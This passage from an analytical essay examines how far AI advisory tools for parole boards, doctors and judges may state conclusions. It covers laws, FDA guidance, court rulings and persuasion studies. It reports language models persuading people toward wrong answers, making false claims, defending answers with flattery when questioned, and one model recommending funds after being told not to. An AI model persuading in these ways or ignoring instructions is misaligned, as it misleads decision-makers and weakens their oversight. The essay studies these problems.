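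Outcomes are also difficult to use in judging whether the board was right to reject a recommendation. Researchers can see what prisoners do when the board releases them against a recommendation to defer, but not what prisoners would have done if the board had followed a recommendation to release them. If few of those released against a recommendation reoffend, the board may be good at spotting exceptions, or it may have released only people who were obviously safe to release despite the instrument's recommendation. The board also influences the outcomes. According to the Colorado State Board of Parole's *Annual Report* (2025), it sets the conditions of parole and presides over the hearings that decide whether to revoke the parole of someone who broke them. A return to prison may therefore reflect the board's strictness as much as the danger the parolee poses.

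A state such as Colorado could copy Dane County's method by withholding the recommendation from a random half of its panels while giving every panel the underlying facts. It could then measure how far the recommendation changed decisions and directly test evidence-only output, which neither bail trial did.

### Louisiana's binding score

In 2024, Louisiana began requiring a low-risk rating for parole, a requirement the parole board cannot override. The rule still applied two years after Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, when ProPublica reviewed its effects along with those of his other parole policies. People convicted of crimes after 1 August 2024 cannot get parole at all, so the score matters for those already in prison by then.

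Route Fifty (2025) reports one objection from legal scholars, that a tool might correctly predict that 40 of 100 prisoners will reoffend but cannot identify which 40. Nobody on a parole board can identify them either. The stronger objection is that a board can ask about things the score leaves out. The Louisiana tool ignores prisoners' efforts to rehabilitate themselves, and the law stops the board from considering those efforts for anyone with a disqualifying rating. Calvin Alexander, whose hearing the state cancelled, told ProPublica that officials had said "there is nothing I can do to change it". A score that prisoners cannot change gives them no reason to take a course or stay out of trouble.

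The number of people leaving on parole has collapsed:

| | Two years before Landry took office | His first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |

Only part of this fall is due to the score. There are two equally correct ways to divide the fall between fewer hearings and the board's own reluctance. If the board had held just 714 hearings but kept granting parole in 48% of them, it would have freed about 343 people, so fewer hearings would account for roughly three-quarters of the fall. If instead it had held all 1,785 hearings and granted parole in 26%, it would have freed about 463, so its reluctance would account for nearly 60% of the fall and the missing hearings for only about 40%.

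The drop in hearings also has several causes. The new law requires three years without a disciplinary offence instead of one. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, pointed out that a 2017 law had widened eligibility and that most of the people it helped had already left prison. He also said that more of the remaining prisoners had committed violent or sexual crimes, which might partly explain the lower grant rate. A new rule that panels must be unanimous and Landry's appointment of five of the board's seven members might also have contributed.

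Critics of the changes can point to the state's own figures, in which 40.3% of people released at the end of their sentences returned to crime within five years, compared with 22.2% of those released on parole. Parole supervision may have helped, but the board also chose parolees it thought were safe, and good choices would produce a gap like this even if supervision did nothing.

The binding rule makes that question harder to answer. Before 2024 the board sometimes paroled people rated moderate risk, such as Alonzo Allen, and researchers could compare their records with the tool's predictions. Now the state will see how prisoners like him behave after release only once they have served their full sentences, when they are older and have no parole officer. Louisiana has therefore stopped collecting the evidence needed to tell whether the line between low and moderate risk is in the wrong place.

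## What current laws and official guidance let a tool say

Most rules let a tool state a conclusion on certain conditions, usually that a person can check it and makes the final decision. Few rules bar a tool from telling the decision-maker what to decide, and few go as far as Louisiana's statute, which lets a risk rating settle whether a prisoner gets a parole hearing. European data protection law, by contrast, can treat a score as a decision even when somebody else formally decides.

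The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans several AI practices outright. The ban that matters most for advisory tools, in force since February 2025, is on using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their behaviour. The ban applies whatever form the output takes. If a system rated Daniel Marsh, the invented prisoner, only from his age, address and a personality test, a parole board in an EU country could not use it even to display a number. A score based partly on his robbery conviction would probably be legal, although the Act would regulate it.

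### Lists and single answers in American clinics

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Developers of exempt software do not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

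1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or makes recommendations to them, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. Its purpose is to let those professionals review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

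Congress therefore expected exempt software to make recommendations, but it wanted doctors to be able to check them, much as courts require expert witnesses to give the reasons for their opinions.

In 2022 the FDA interpreted the third condition narrowly. It accepted a list of options, even a prioritized one, as a recommendation. But it classed software as a device if it gave a single diagnosis or treatment, a risk score, or a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. It considered each of these a specific "output or directive" that replaced the doctor's judgment.

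The agency cited automation bias, arguing that doctors are more likely to accept a single output without considering other information, and referred to a 2004 conference paper. Later evidence gives little reason to think that lists prevent over-reliance. Spitzer and colleagues' comparison of ranked lists with single diagnoses was imperfect, but it did not show that they do.

The interpretation also made it easy for developers to comply in form only. If clinical guidelines pointed to one antibiotic for a patient, software that displayed only that drug was a device. If the developer added two inferior drugs beneath it, the output became a prioritised list and could qualify for the exemption, although the doctor could still see which drug ranked first. Frier Levitt, a law firm, reports that critics accused the agency of forcing developers to "build artificial choice into tools".

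In its January 2026 revision of *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA still holds that a single specific output fails the third condition. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules where only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets every other condition. The table shows how both versions of the guidance apply to outputs for health professionals, assuming that the software uses ordinary medical records and explains the basis for its outputs.

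| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments for an irregular heart rhythm | Exempt | Exempt |
| One antibiotic, based on symptoms and history | Device | Device, but no enforcement if it is the only appropriate option |
| Risk of a future heart attack or similar event | Device | Device, but no enforcement |
| Risk of such an event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
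| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | Device |

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA did not change its interpretation of the statute. The FDA also did not define how a developer should judge that only one option is clinically appropriate. A developer whose software displays a single recommendation is therefore still legally selling a device, and depends on the FDA's choice not to enforce the device requirements. The FDA could reverse that choice by revising the guidance again, without a vote in Congress.

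For the FDA, urgency now matters more than the number of options a tool gives. The agency does not object to software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, if doctors use it to plan with the patient. It does regulate software that predicts death in hospital from nearly live measurements and guides immediate treatment. Both might display "18%", but a doctor has time to question only the first. Rosbach and colleagues similarly found that an AI estimate influenced pathology experts more under time pressure. Because urgency matters, the trauma display tested by Mastrianni and colleagues would count as a device under either version of the guidance once it recommended a transfusion.

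Developers can meet the fourth condition without showing that doctors check anything. The FDA recommends that they describe the intended patients, the inputs, the method and the results of validation studies in plain language. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data, which the trauma synthesis did not do. This information makes review possible, but the statutory test is the software's purpose, not how doctors use it. The agency says only that some developers "may need" to test usability. In Kornowicz's experiment, more than a third of the people who could call up evidence on both sides did not do so for every case.

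The exemption also covers only advice to professionals. Software that gives the same recommendation to patients or their carers is a device, even if it explains its reasoning fully. That distinction makes sense if the safeguard is the reader's ability to check the advice, since patients usually have less medical knowledge.

### A proposed scale of directiveness

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes judging risk on two scales, one for what the software does and one for the consequences of relying on a wrong output. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* lists the four steps on the first scale: non-directive, action-directing, acting under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous.

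According to MedTech Dive, a risk score would be on the lowest step, whereas the 2022 guidance grouped scores with treatment instructions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a score with a strongly worded recommendation, which would rank higher. Adam and colleagues' experiment with instructions and flags gives some support for separating the two by wording, although a score can gain force with use, as it did in Louisiana.

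Developers would have a strong incentive to soften their wording. A system could replace "start anticoagulants" with "patients like this usually benefit from anticoagulants", and the doctor would draw the same conclusion. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the FDA is asking about one version of this problem, whether the advice "talk to your doctor" makes an output for patients any less directive. The FDA also recognises that a chatbot can begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do, so it is considering whether to assess risk over whole conversations. Reicherts and colleagues' experience supports that approach, because their language model occasionally recommended funds after they had instructed it not to.

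The FDA's discussion paper has no legal force, and the agency set 19 October 2026 as the deadline for comments. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices and how much evidence a developer would need for each combination of activity and consequence. Covington warns that formal guidance could be years away. Until then, the January 2026 guidance remains the agency's position on what decision-support software can output without counting as a device.

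### American and English courts

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. A report to the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a formula its maker kept secret, and that the scores described groups rather than him as an individual.

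The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.

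*Loomis* therefore lets the judge see both the score and the label but restricts how the judge may use them. The dice experiments give reason to doubt that this works. The requirement for independent reasons is also easy to satisfy even when the label has changed the sentence. A judge who would have chosen four years, but chooses six after seeing "high risk", can still cite the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, and those reasons would not reveal that the label added two years. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, a distinction that is even harder to check from outside.

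Virginia's legislature chose a broader rule that applies from July 2025. The responsible official must make decisions about pretrial detention, prosecution, sentencing, probation, parole and several related matters, and none may be made without a human decision-maker's involvement. People can challenge the use of an AI recommendation or prediction in any way the law already permits. The legislature plainly expected officials to receive recommendations. The statute would prohibit a parole system from refusing release automatically on the basis of an AI rating, but a panel member who spent ten seconds approving "do not release" would arguably be involved. The right to object may be a better safeguard, although a prisoner can use it only if he knows that the panel received a recommendation.

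Guidance for judges is mostly about chatbots. The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) summarises an interim policy that the state's courts adopted in October 2025. Judges and staff may use AI to help with their work, but they must not let it judge or decide for them. They may use only approved generative AI programs, must check the output for errors and bias, and must complete training. The approved programs initially included ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

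That principle limits how far a judge may defer to the software, but not what the software may output. An approved program asked to summarise the arguments on a motion might add a suggested ruling, which the judge would have to disregard or assess independently. The New York State Unified Court System says that approval of a program means only that it is technologically safe, not that it suits every task. A judge can also forbid staff to use it for a particular task, so one judge could adopt an evidence-only rule for a whole office while another asked clerks for AI-drafted conclusions.

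The guidance for judges in England and Wales, which the judiciary last revised in October 2025, comes closer to separating evidence from verdict. It accepts that AI can help to summarise text, provided the judge checks the summary and remains personally responsible for everything issued in the judge's name. But it advises against using AI for legal analysis, on the grounds that public chatbots do not reason convincingly about law. Unlike a reason based on who should make the judgment, this one weakens as the software improves.

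The American training text *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2023) lists "AI predicts; it does not conclude" among its nine lessons. The 18% on Marsh's screen is a prediction, but if the panel refuses everyone above 10%, that prediction in effect decides the outcome. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025) urges judges to ask whether an algorithm, a human or both made any judicial decision, and whether the record is clear enough for review and appeal. These questions are about how a tool is used, so a developer cannot answer them by changing the label on a screen.

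### Machine conclusions as evidence

When a machine's conclusion goes to a jury, there may be no witness to question about it. Stafford Rosenbaum's *When AI Provides Courtroom Expertise* gives the example of a doorbell camera. Its video is ordinary evidence, but software that identifies a face or flags behaviour as unusual is interpreting it. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to such interpretations when a party offers them without an expert. The judge would examine whether the method is reliable and whether the system applied it reliably to the facts.

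Supporters of the proposed rule want to stop lawyers from using software to avoid the checks that apply to human experts. Stafford Rosenbaum reports that some critics fear the rule could require hearings about breathalysers and medical scanners, while others think existing rules already let judges exclude unreliable output. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025. It is not in force and, on the usual timetable, could not take effect before December 2027, even if every required body approved it without delay.

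Proposed Rule 707 would let a reliable system give the jury a conclusion as well as evidence. The system might even fall outside Rule 704(b), because that rule's ban on opinions about a defendant's mental state refers to an "expert witness". Courts could well extend the ban to software, but the proposed rule would not. It would also have little effect on advisory systems for judges, because most of the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to bail and sentencing hearings. A court could therefore hold a reliability hearing before a jury saw a risk score, but none before a judge used the same score to set bail.

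### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act classes much of the advisory software for courts and prisons as high-risk. This includes systems that help judicial authorities research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending. Clinical software usually qualifies as high-risk because it forms part of a medical device that needs outside assessment under EU product law, though the Act also lists emergency triage systems. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep technical documentation and test accuracy, but their systems may still offer a recommendation.

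A provider can avoid the high-risk category for one of the listed uses if the system poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the decision, and does only a limited job, such as a preparatory task for a later assessment. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, give indexing, searching and translating files as examples. A tool that let Marsh's panel search his documents would probably qualify. His risk score would not, because the exception is never available to a system that profiles people, and estimating his chance of reoffending is profiling.

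The two-column summary is harder to classify. Copying dates and test results from Marsh's file looks preparatory. Placing his failed drug test under "against release" requires judging what it shows about him, which may amount to profiling. A provider could call the tool a document organiser and never display a score, yet have it list nine points against release above two in favour. The Act's test of material influence should cover a summary that steers the panel this way. But the provider makes and documents the initial assessment itself, so a regulator might discover the problem only after panels had used the tool for months.

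High-risk systems must also allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. The Act requires providers to help them stay aware of automation bias. The oversight duty assumes that the system will state conclusions, since a bundle of documents contains nothing to override. A provider could technically comply by adding an override button that nobody uses, especially if agreeing takes one click and overriding takes several, as in *SimClinician*.

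These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since 27 July had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Some tools may never be subject to the duties, because the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A simple points table might therefore be exempt even if it displays the same "moderate risk" as a machine-learning model.

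### Scores that count as decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only prepared a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2023 because it would have left a gap in the law. The agency could have refused to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. Under the ruling, the agency's calculation counts as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

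Under the ruling, SCHUFA and similar agencies can still calculate scores if one of three GDPR exceptions covers them: the automated decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Someone affected by a decision under the contract or consent exceptions can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. The ruling does not automatically extend to Marsh, because a separate EU directive governs how criminal justice authorities process personal data. That directive has its own rule on automated decisions, which the court was not interpreting.

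The table shows how three of these regimes would treat each of the seven levels of output. The cases are a clinical version for non-urgent decisions under the FDA's 2026 guidance, Marsh's panel in an EU country, and a lender's version under the GDPR.

| Output | FDA guidance, clinic | AI Act, parole panel | GDPR, lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Not decision support if the software only displays them | Probably preparatory | Not a decision |
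| Organised evidence | Exempt if the doctor can review its basis | Unclear, high-risk if it profiles Marsh | Unlikely to be a decision |
| Answer to an intermediate question | Device, but no enforcement if only one answer is appropriate | High-risk | A decision if the lender draws strongly on it |
| Risk score | Device, but often no enforcement | High-risk | A decision if the lender draws strongly on it |
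| Label | Same as the score | High-risk | A decision if the lender draws strongly on it |
| Recommendation | Device, but no enforcement if only one option is appropriate | High-risk | A decision if the lender draws strongly on it |
| Default | Device if it directs the doctor | High-risk | A decision if it takes effect without real human input |

None of the three draws its main line just below the recommendation, where supporters of evidence-only output would put it. The AI Act treats an intermediate answer the same as a recommendation or anything stronger. *Loomis* concerned only scores and labels, though its limits would make little sense if a judge could avoid them by asking the same tool for a recommended sentence. Virginia's law lets a tool go as far as recommending a decision, as long as an official makes it. That law may not permit a default that takes effect unless an official acts,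 because if the panel did nothing before 14 March, Marsh would be refused without anyone having decided it.

The SCHUFA test is the hardest to satisfy through formal changes alone, because it depends on what the recipient does with the output. Renaming a score "background information" would not help if lenders still refused nearly everyone who scored badly. But the court set no percentage for deciding when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so a lender could approve a few low scorers and claim to exercise its own judgment. The agency may also not know how each customer uses the score.

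Refusal rates would not show whether a lender's staff relied on the score either. Judicial officers in Dane County often agreed with recommendations they had never seen, and the staff might likewise have refused most of the same applicants without the score.

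## When the system is more persuasive than a human adviser

Courts restricted expert opinion because they worried about the influence of human witnesses. In text conversations, language models have proved more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. That could be a reason to stop them from stating conclusions, but it could also make such a limit pointless, because a persuasive system may lead a panel to a conclusion without stating it.

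### Contests with debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

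Prizes of up to £1,000 for the best experts gave the human persuaders good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
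| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant.

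The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. It lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and pace, and then it did no better than the coached debaters.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

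Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. But fading would not help a prisoner or patient much, because a parole panel or doctor may act on the advice the same day.

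### Many claims, some of them false

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers restricted it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, so it does not prove that more claims caused more persuasion. If they did, each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

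Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern among 76,977 British adults who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

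Overall, 81% of the claims in these conversations were accurate, but the instruction to use facts made the models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, because when the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

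Much of the persuasive effect remains without a conversation. In two versions of the study, some people only read a 200-word message written by the AI. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message in one version and 52% more persuasive in the other, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect. A parole panel that reads a written summary without chatting with the system could still be influenced in this way.

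### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Political questions rarely have agreed answers, so these experiments do not show how often an AI talks people into a mistake. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. For the first four discussions, the researchers told it to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Students learned the correct answer after each discussion.

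In the fifth discussion, the AI always disagreed with the student's first answer. Students who had found the AI right in all four earlier discussions switched to its answer in 95% of cases, and those who had found it wrong in all four still switched in 61%. The researchers had chosen a question each student was unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

The AI was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. In the accuracy condition used earlier, *s* was 0.76 and *w* was 0.82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students' accuracy on the fifth question was 51% before the discussion and 47% after.

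When Jones and colleagues stopped telling people the correct answers, an AI's record of wrong answers no longer made people more cautious. A consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, while a consistently right one persuaded them 38% of the time. Parole boards are closer to this situation, since they seldom learn whether refusing parole was a mistake.

Another of the experiments compared conversations with the AI to a bare statement of the answer, such as "The correct answer is: A". The conversations were substantially more persuasive. A rule that removed only the verdict could therefore leave the more persuasive part, the arguments, in place. However, the experiment did not test arguments alone, because the AI also took a side in the conversations.

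Explanations can also make dishonest advice more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation* (2024), participants rated how far they believed news headlines after an AI had classified them as true or false. The more people trusted AI, the more deceptive classifications raised their belief in false headlines, with or without an explanation.

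Fregosi's *How to Explain in XAI?* describes earlier work with colleagues in which misleading explanations made people's decisions worse even though the AI's recommendations were accurate. This raises a concern about evidence-only output, because it consists entirely of explanatory material, which is what caused the harm in those cases.

### From political opinions to case files

Among people who began as opponents, 48% supported the proposal after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various kinds of human persuader. These figures are more relevant than a shift of 13 points on an opinion scale, which does not mean 13 more changed decisions in every 100. Someone who moves from 20 to 33 on the scale still opposes the proposal.

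Judges and doctors also have resources that these participants lacked. A judge hears from both sides and can read the file, and a doctor can examine the patient. In the political experiments, knowing more about the issue gave only modest protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 points among those who knew more. However, general knowledge of a subject such as housing policy is different from access to a defendant's records.

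The trauma experiment described earlier suggests that professionals may be harder to mislead. Doctors and other providers switched to the advised answer about 23% of the time when it was right and about 6% when it was wrong, compared with 76% and 82% for the students. They resisted advice more and were better at judging it. But expertise may explain only part of the difference, because the providers saw a brief recommendation under time pressure, while the students had a full conversation about a question they found hard.

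Longer advice did not always persuade radiologists more. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words and the single diagnosis 63, yet radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses at similar rates with both. As reported earlier, they accepted wrong diagnoses much more often with the ranked lists, which averaged 209 words. Faulty reasoning did not deter them either, since when the list's first diagnosis was wrong, they gave it 63% of the time if its explanation was correct and 80% of the time if the explanation was also wrong.

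None of this directly tests whether a fluent AI sways professionals more than a human expert does. The review *Augmentation or erosion* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this. In the legal experiment *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two advocates argue before a judge, but the judge is a language model. The clinic trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* suggested that the effect may be small in ordinary practice.

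Ease of checking is likely to matter more than job title. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to an AI when its output was harder to verify. During a hearing, a parole panel can check the date of Daniel Marsh's failed drug test against the file in a few seconds, but it has no time for the literature search needed to check a claim that men with his history usually relapse.

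### Two advisers on opposite sides

If one AI can talk a person into a mistake, a second one arguing the opposite side might correct it. Researchers call this arrangement "debate" and have proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), members of the public chose between two statements about an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending a different statement, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a second group, who dealt with a single AI defending one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

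The second group started ten points higher, so it had fewer mistakes to correct. The two groups finished about nine points apart, which could easily be chance, since the five human experiments had only 507 participants in total. The single adviser was also a weak comparison, because the researchers had it argue for the wrong answer half the time. The experiment does not show that debate works better than an adviser that gives its own answer and is right in 85% of cases.

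Carro and colleagues report that, in previous experiments, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. When everyone had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A parole panel with the whole file is closer to the second situation, unless the file is so long that nobody reads it all. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested a setup in which both the debaters and the single adviser had to cite reference sources, which gives the judge something to check.

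How a panel combines its members' views may also matter. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. In a separate test, accuracy was 63.0% before the judges discussed the case and 62.2% afterwards. If parole panels behaved the same way, they could record each member's view before the discussion without losing accuracy, and a reviewer could see who had changed their mind.

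When two advisers argue for opposing answers, one of them has to make a persuasive case for the wrong one. Judicial AI shows doctors two rival diagnoses, with justifications that Fregosi calls "not necessarily factual". Fregosi expects clinicians to be more accurate with a single recommendation, but hopes the rival explanations will make them feel more responsible for the decision.

### Persuasion without a verdict

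A system can mislead a careful reader even when all its output is true. Suppose officers found a phone in a cell that Marsh shared with another man, and the panel wants to know whose it was. With no other information, the odds are even. The file has ten independent items of evidence. Five are twice as probable if the phone was Marsh's as if it was the other man's (a likelihood ratio of 2), and the other five are half as probable (a ratio of 1/2).

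whole file: 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1

The evidence cancels out, and the probability stays at 50%. But suppose the system shows all five items that point to Marsh and only one that points to his cellmate:

items shown: 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 16

The odds are now 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. Every item is true, and the system has given no verdict on whose phone it was. A panel member who did the arithmetic correctly would still be badly wrong, because she would have assumed the display was complete.

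Telling her that she has seen "6 of 10 items" may not fix this. If she guesses that the other four are evenly split, she stays at 94%. She gets back to 50% only if she realises that all four point to the cellmate.

Repetition can have a similar effect. One item with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the probability from 50% to 67%. If the system states the same fact in three ways and the panel counts it three times, the ratio becomes 8 and the probability 89%. An AI that makes dozens of claims has many opportunities to repeat facts this way.

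People who write reports select evidence too, but a probation officer might draft a summary twice, while a program could compare thousands of versions. There are more than 1,000 ways to select evidence from a file with ten items, and more than a trillion from a file with 40. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) argues that the difficulty of finding a persuasive message affects when and where persuasion happens, and that theorists have mostly ignored this difficulty.

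A developer could produce slanted output without meaning to. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A company that tuned a parole display to please panel members, or to reduce how many cases they sent back with questions, might end up with one-sided summaries.

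### What persuasiveness does to the reasons for a bar

A more persuasive adviser strengthens some of the six traditional reasons for barring conclusions and undermines others.

The argument that the decision belongs to the panel is unaffected, since even a very persuasive system leaves the panel's legal power intact.

Excessive deference is a more serious worry when the system is more persuasive than a human adviser, but this worry gives less support to a ban on conclusions alone. If the AI persuaded people mainly through the number of claims it made, removing its stated conclusion would have left most of its influence intact. The phone example has no stated conclusion to remove. Protecting panels from persuasion therefore requires limiting the evidence as well.

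A more persuasive system strengthens the argument from value judgments. Political proposals depend partly on values, and the AI changed people's minds about them. It might also persuade a panel to adopt a stricter threshold for release. Marsh's risk is 18%, so a panel that would have released anyone below 25% will refuse him if the system convinces it that the limit should be 10%. A ban based on this argument should cover arguments for a particular threshold as well as the words "do not release".

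An adviser's incomplete view of the evidence is also more worrying when the adviser is persuasive. Once the display has made the panel 94% sure that the phone was Marsh's, what he says at the hearing would have to be 16 times as probable if the phone was his cellmate's as if it was his own, just to bring the odds back to even. A one-sided list of evidence can sway the panel as effectively as a stated conclusion, so this concern is a better reason to withhold the system's whole case until after the hearing than to remove only its conclusion.

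Language models weaken the argument from responsibility. Its supporters hoped that a panel without a recommendation would have to find its own reasons. But a language model can supply those reasons, and the panel can copy them into a well-written decision without thinking them through.

Cross-examination also loses some of its value. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. When they questioned its answers, its replies defended those answers with more statistics. If they persisted, the replies added apologies and flattery but kept the same conclusion. Walsh doesn't say how many consultants gave in, so the account doesn't show how often questioning fails. The number of claims to check is also an obstacle. If checking one took two minutes, checking 37 would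 take 74 minutes.

### The case for letting a persuasive system conclude

A system may be persuasive because it is right. By the earlier formula, if it is more accurate than its users, they gain by switching to its answer more often, even if they cannot tell its good advice from its bad. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time and the AI 95%. If doctors switch in 40% of the cases where only the doctor or only the AI is right, their accuracy rises by 8 points. If a more persuasive AI gets them to switch in 80% of those cases, it rises by 16. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, their accuracy instead falls by 6 points at the lower switching rate and 12 at the higher. Since persuasiveness increases the benefit of a good system as well as the harm of a bad one, a hospital with a very accurate system should want its doctors to find it convincing.

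The hospital needs to know which kind of system it has, and it can find out more easily if the system states its conclusions. If the system names a diagnosis for 1,000 patients, the hospital can later count how many it got right. It can't do this if the system only lists findings for and against each disease. Researchers could ask doctors what they concluded from the lists, but that would measure the doctors as well as the system. The advantage of stated conclusions is smaller in parole, where the board can check the system's predictions only for people it releases.

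An open recommendation is also easier to dispute. If the screen shows "Do not release", Marsh's lawyer knows what to argue against and can ask for the reasons. If it shows a slanted selection of the evidence, the lawyer first has to go through the file to discover that four items are missing.

An AI adviser should be compared with the advice people would otherwise get. Human advocates also leave things out. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI models' claims were more accurate on average than those of the human persuaders, while other models were far less accurate. Replacing a careless human summary with a careful AI one could make a panel better informed, even if the AI is more persuasive.

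### Remedies aimed at the evidence

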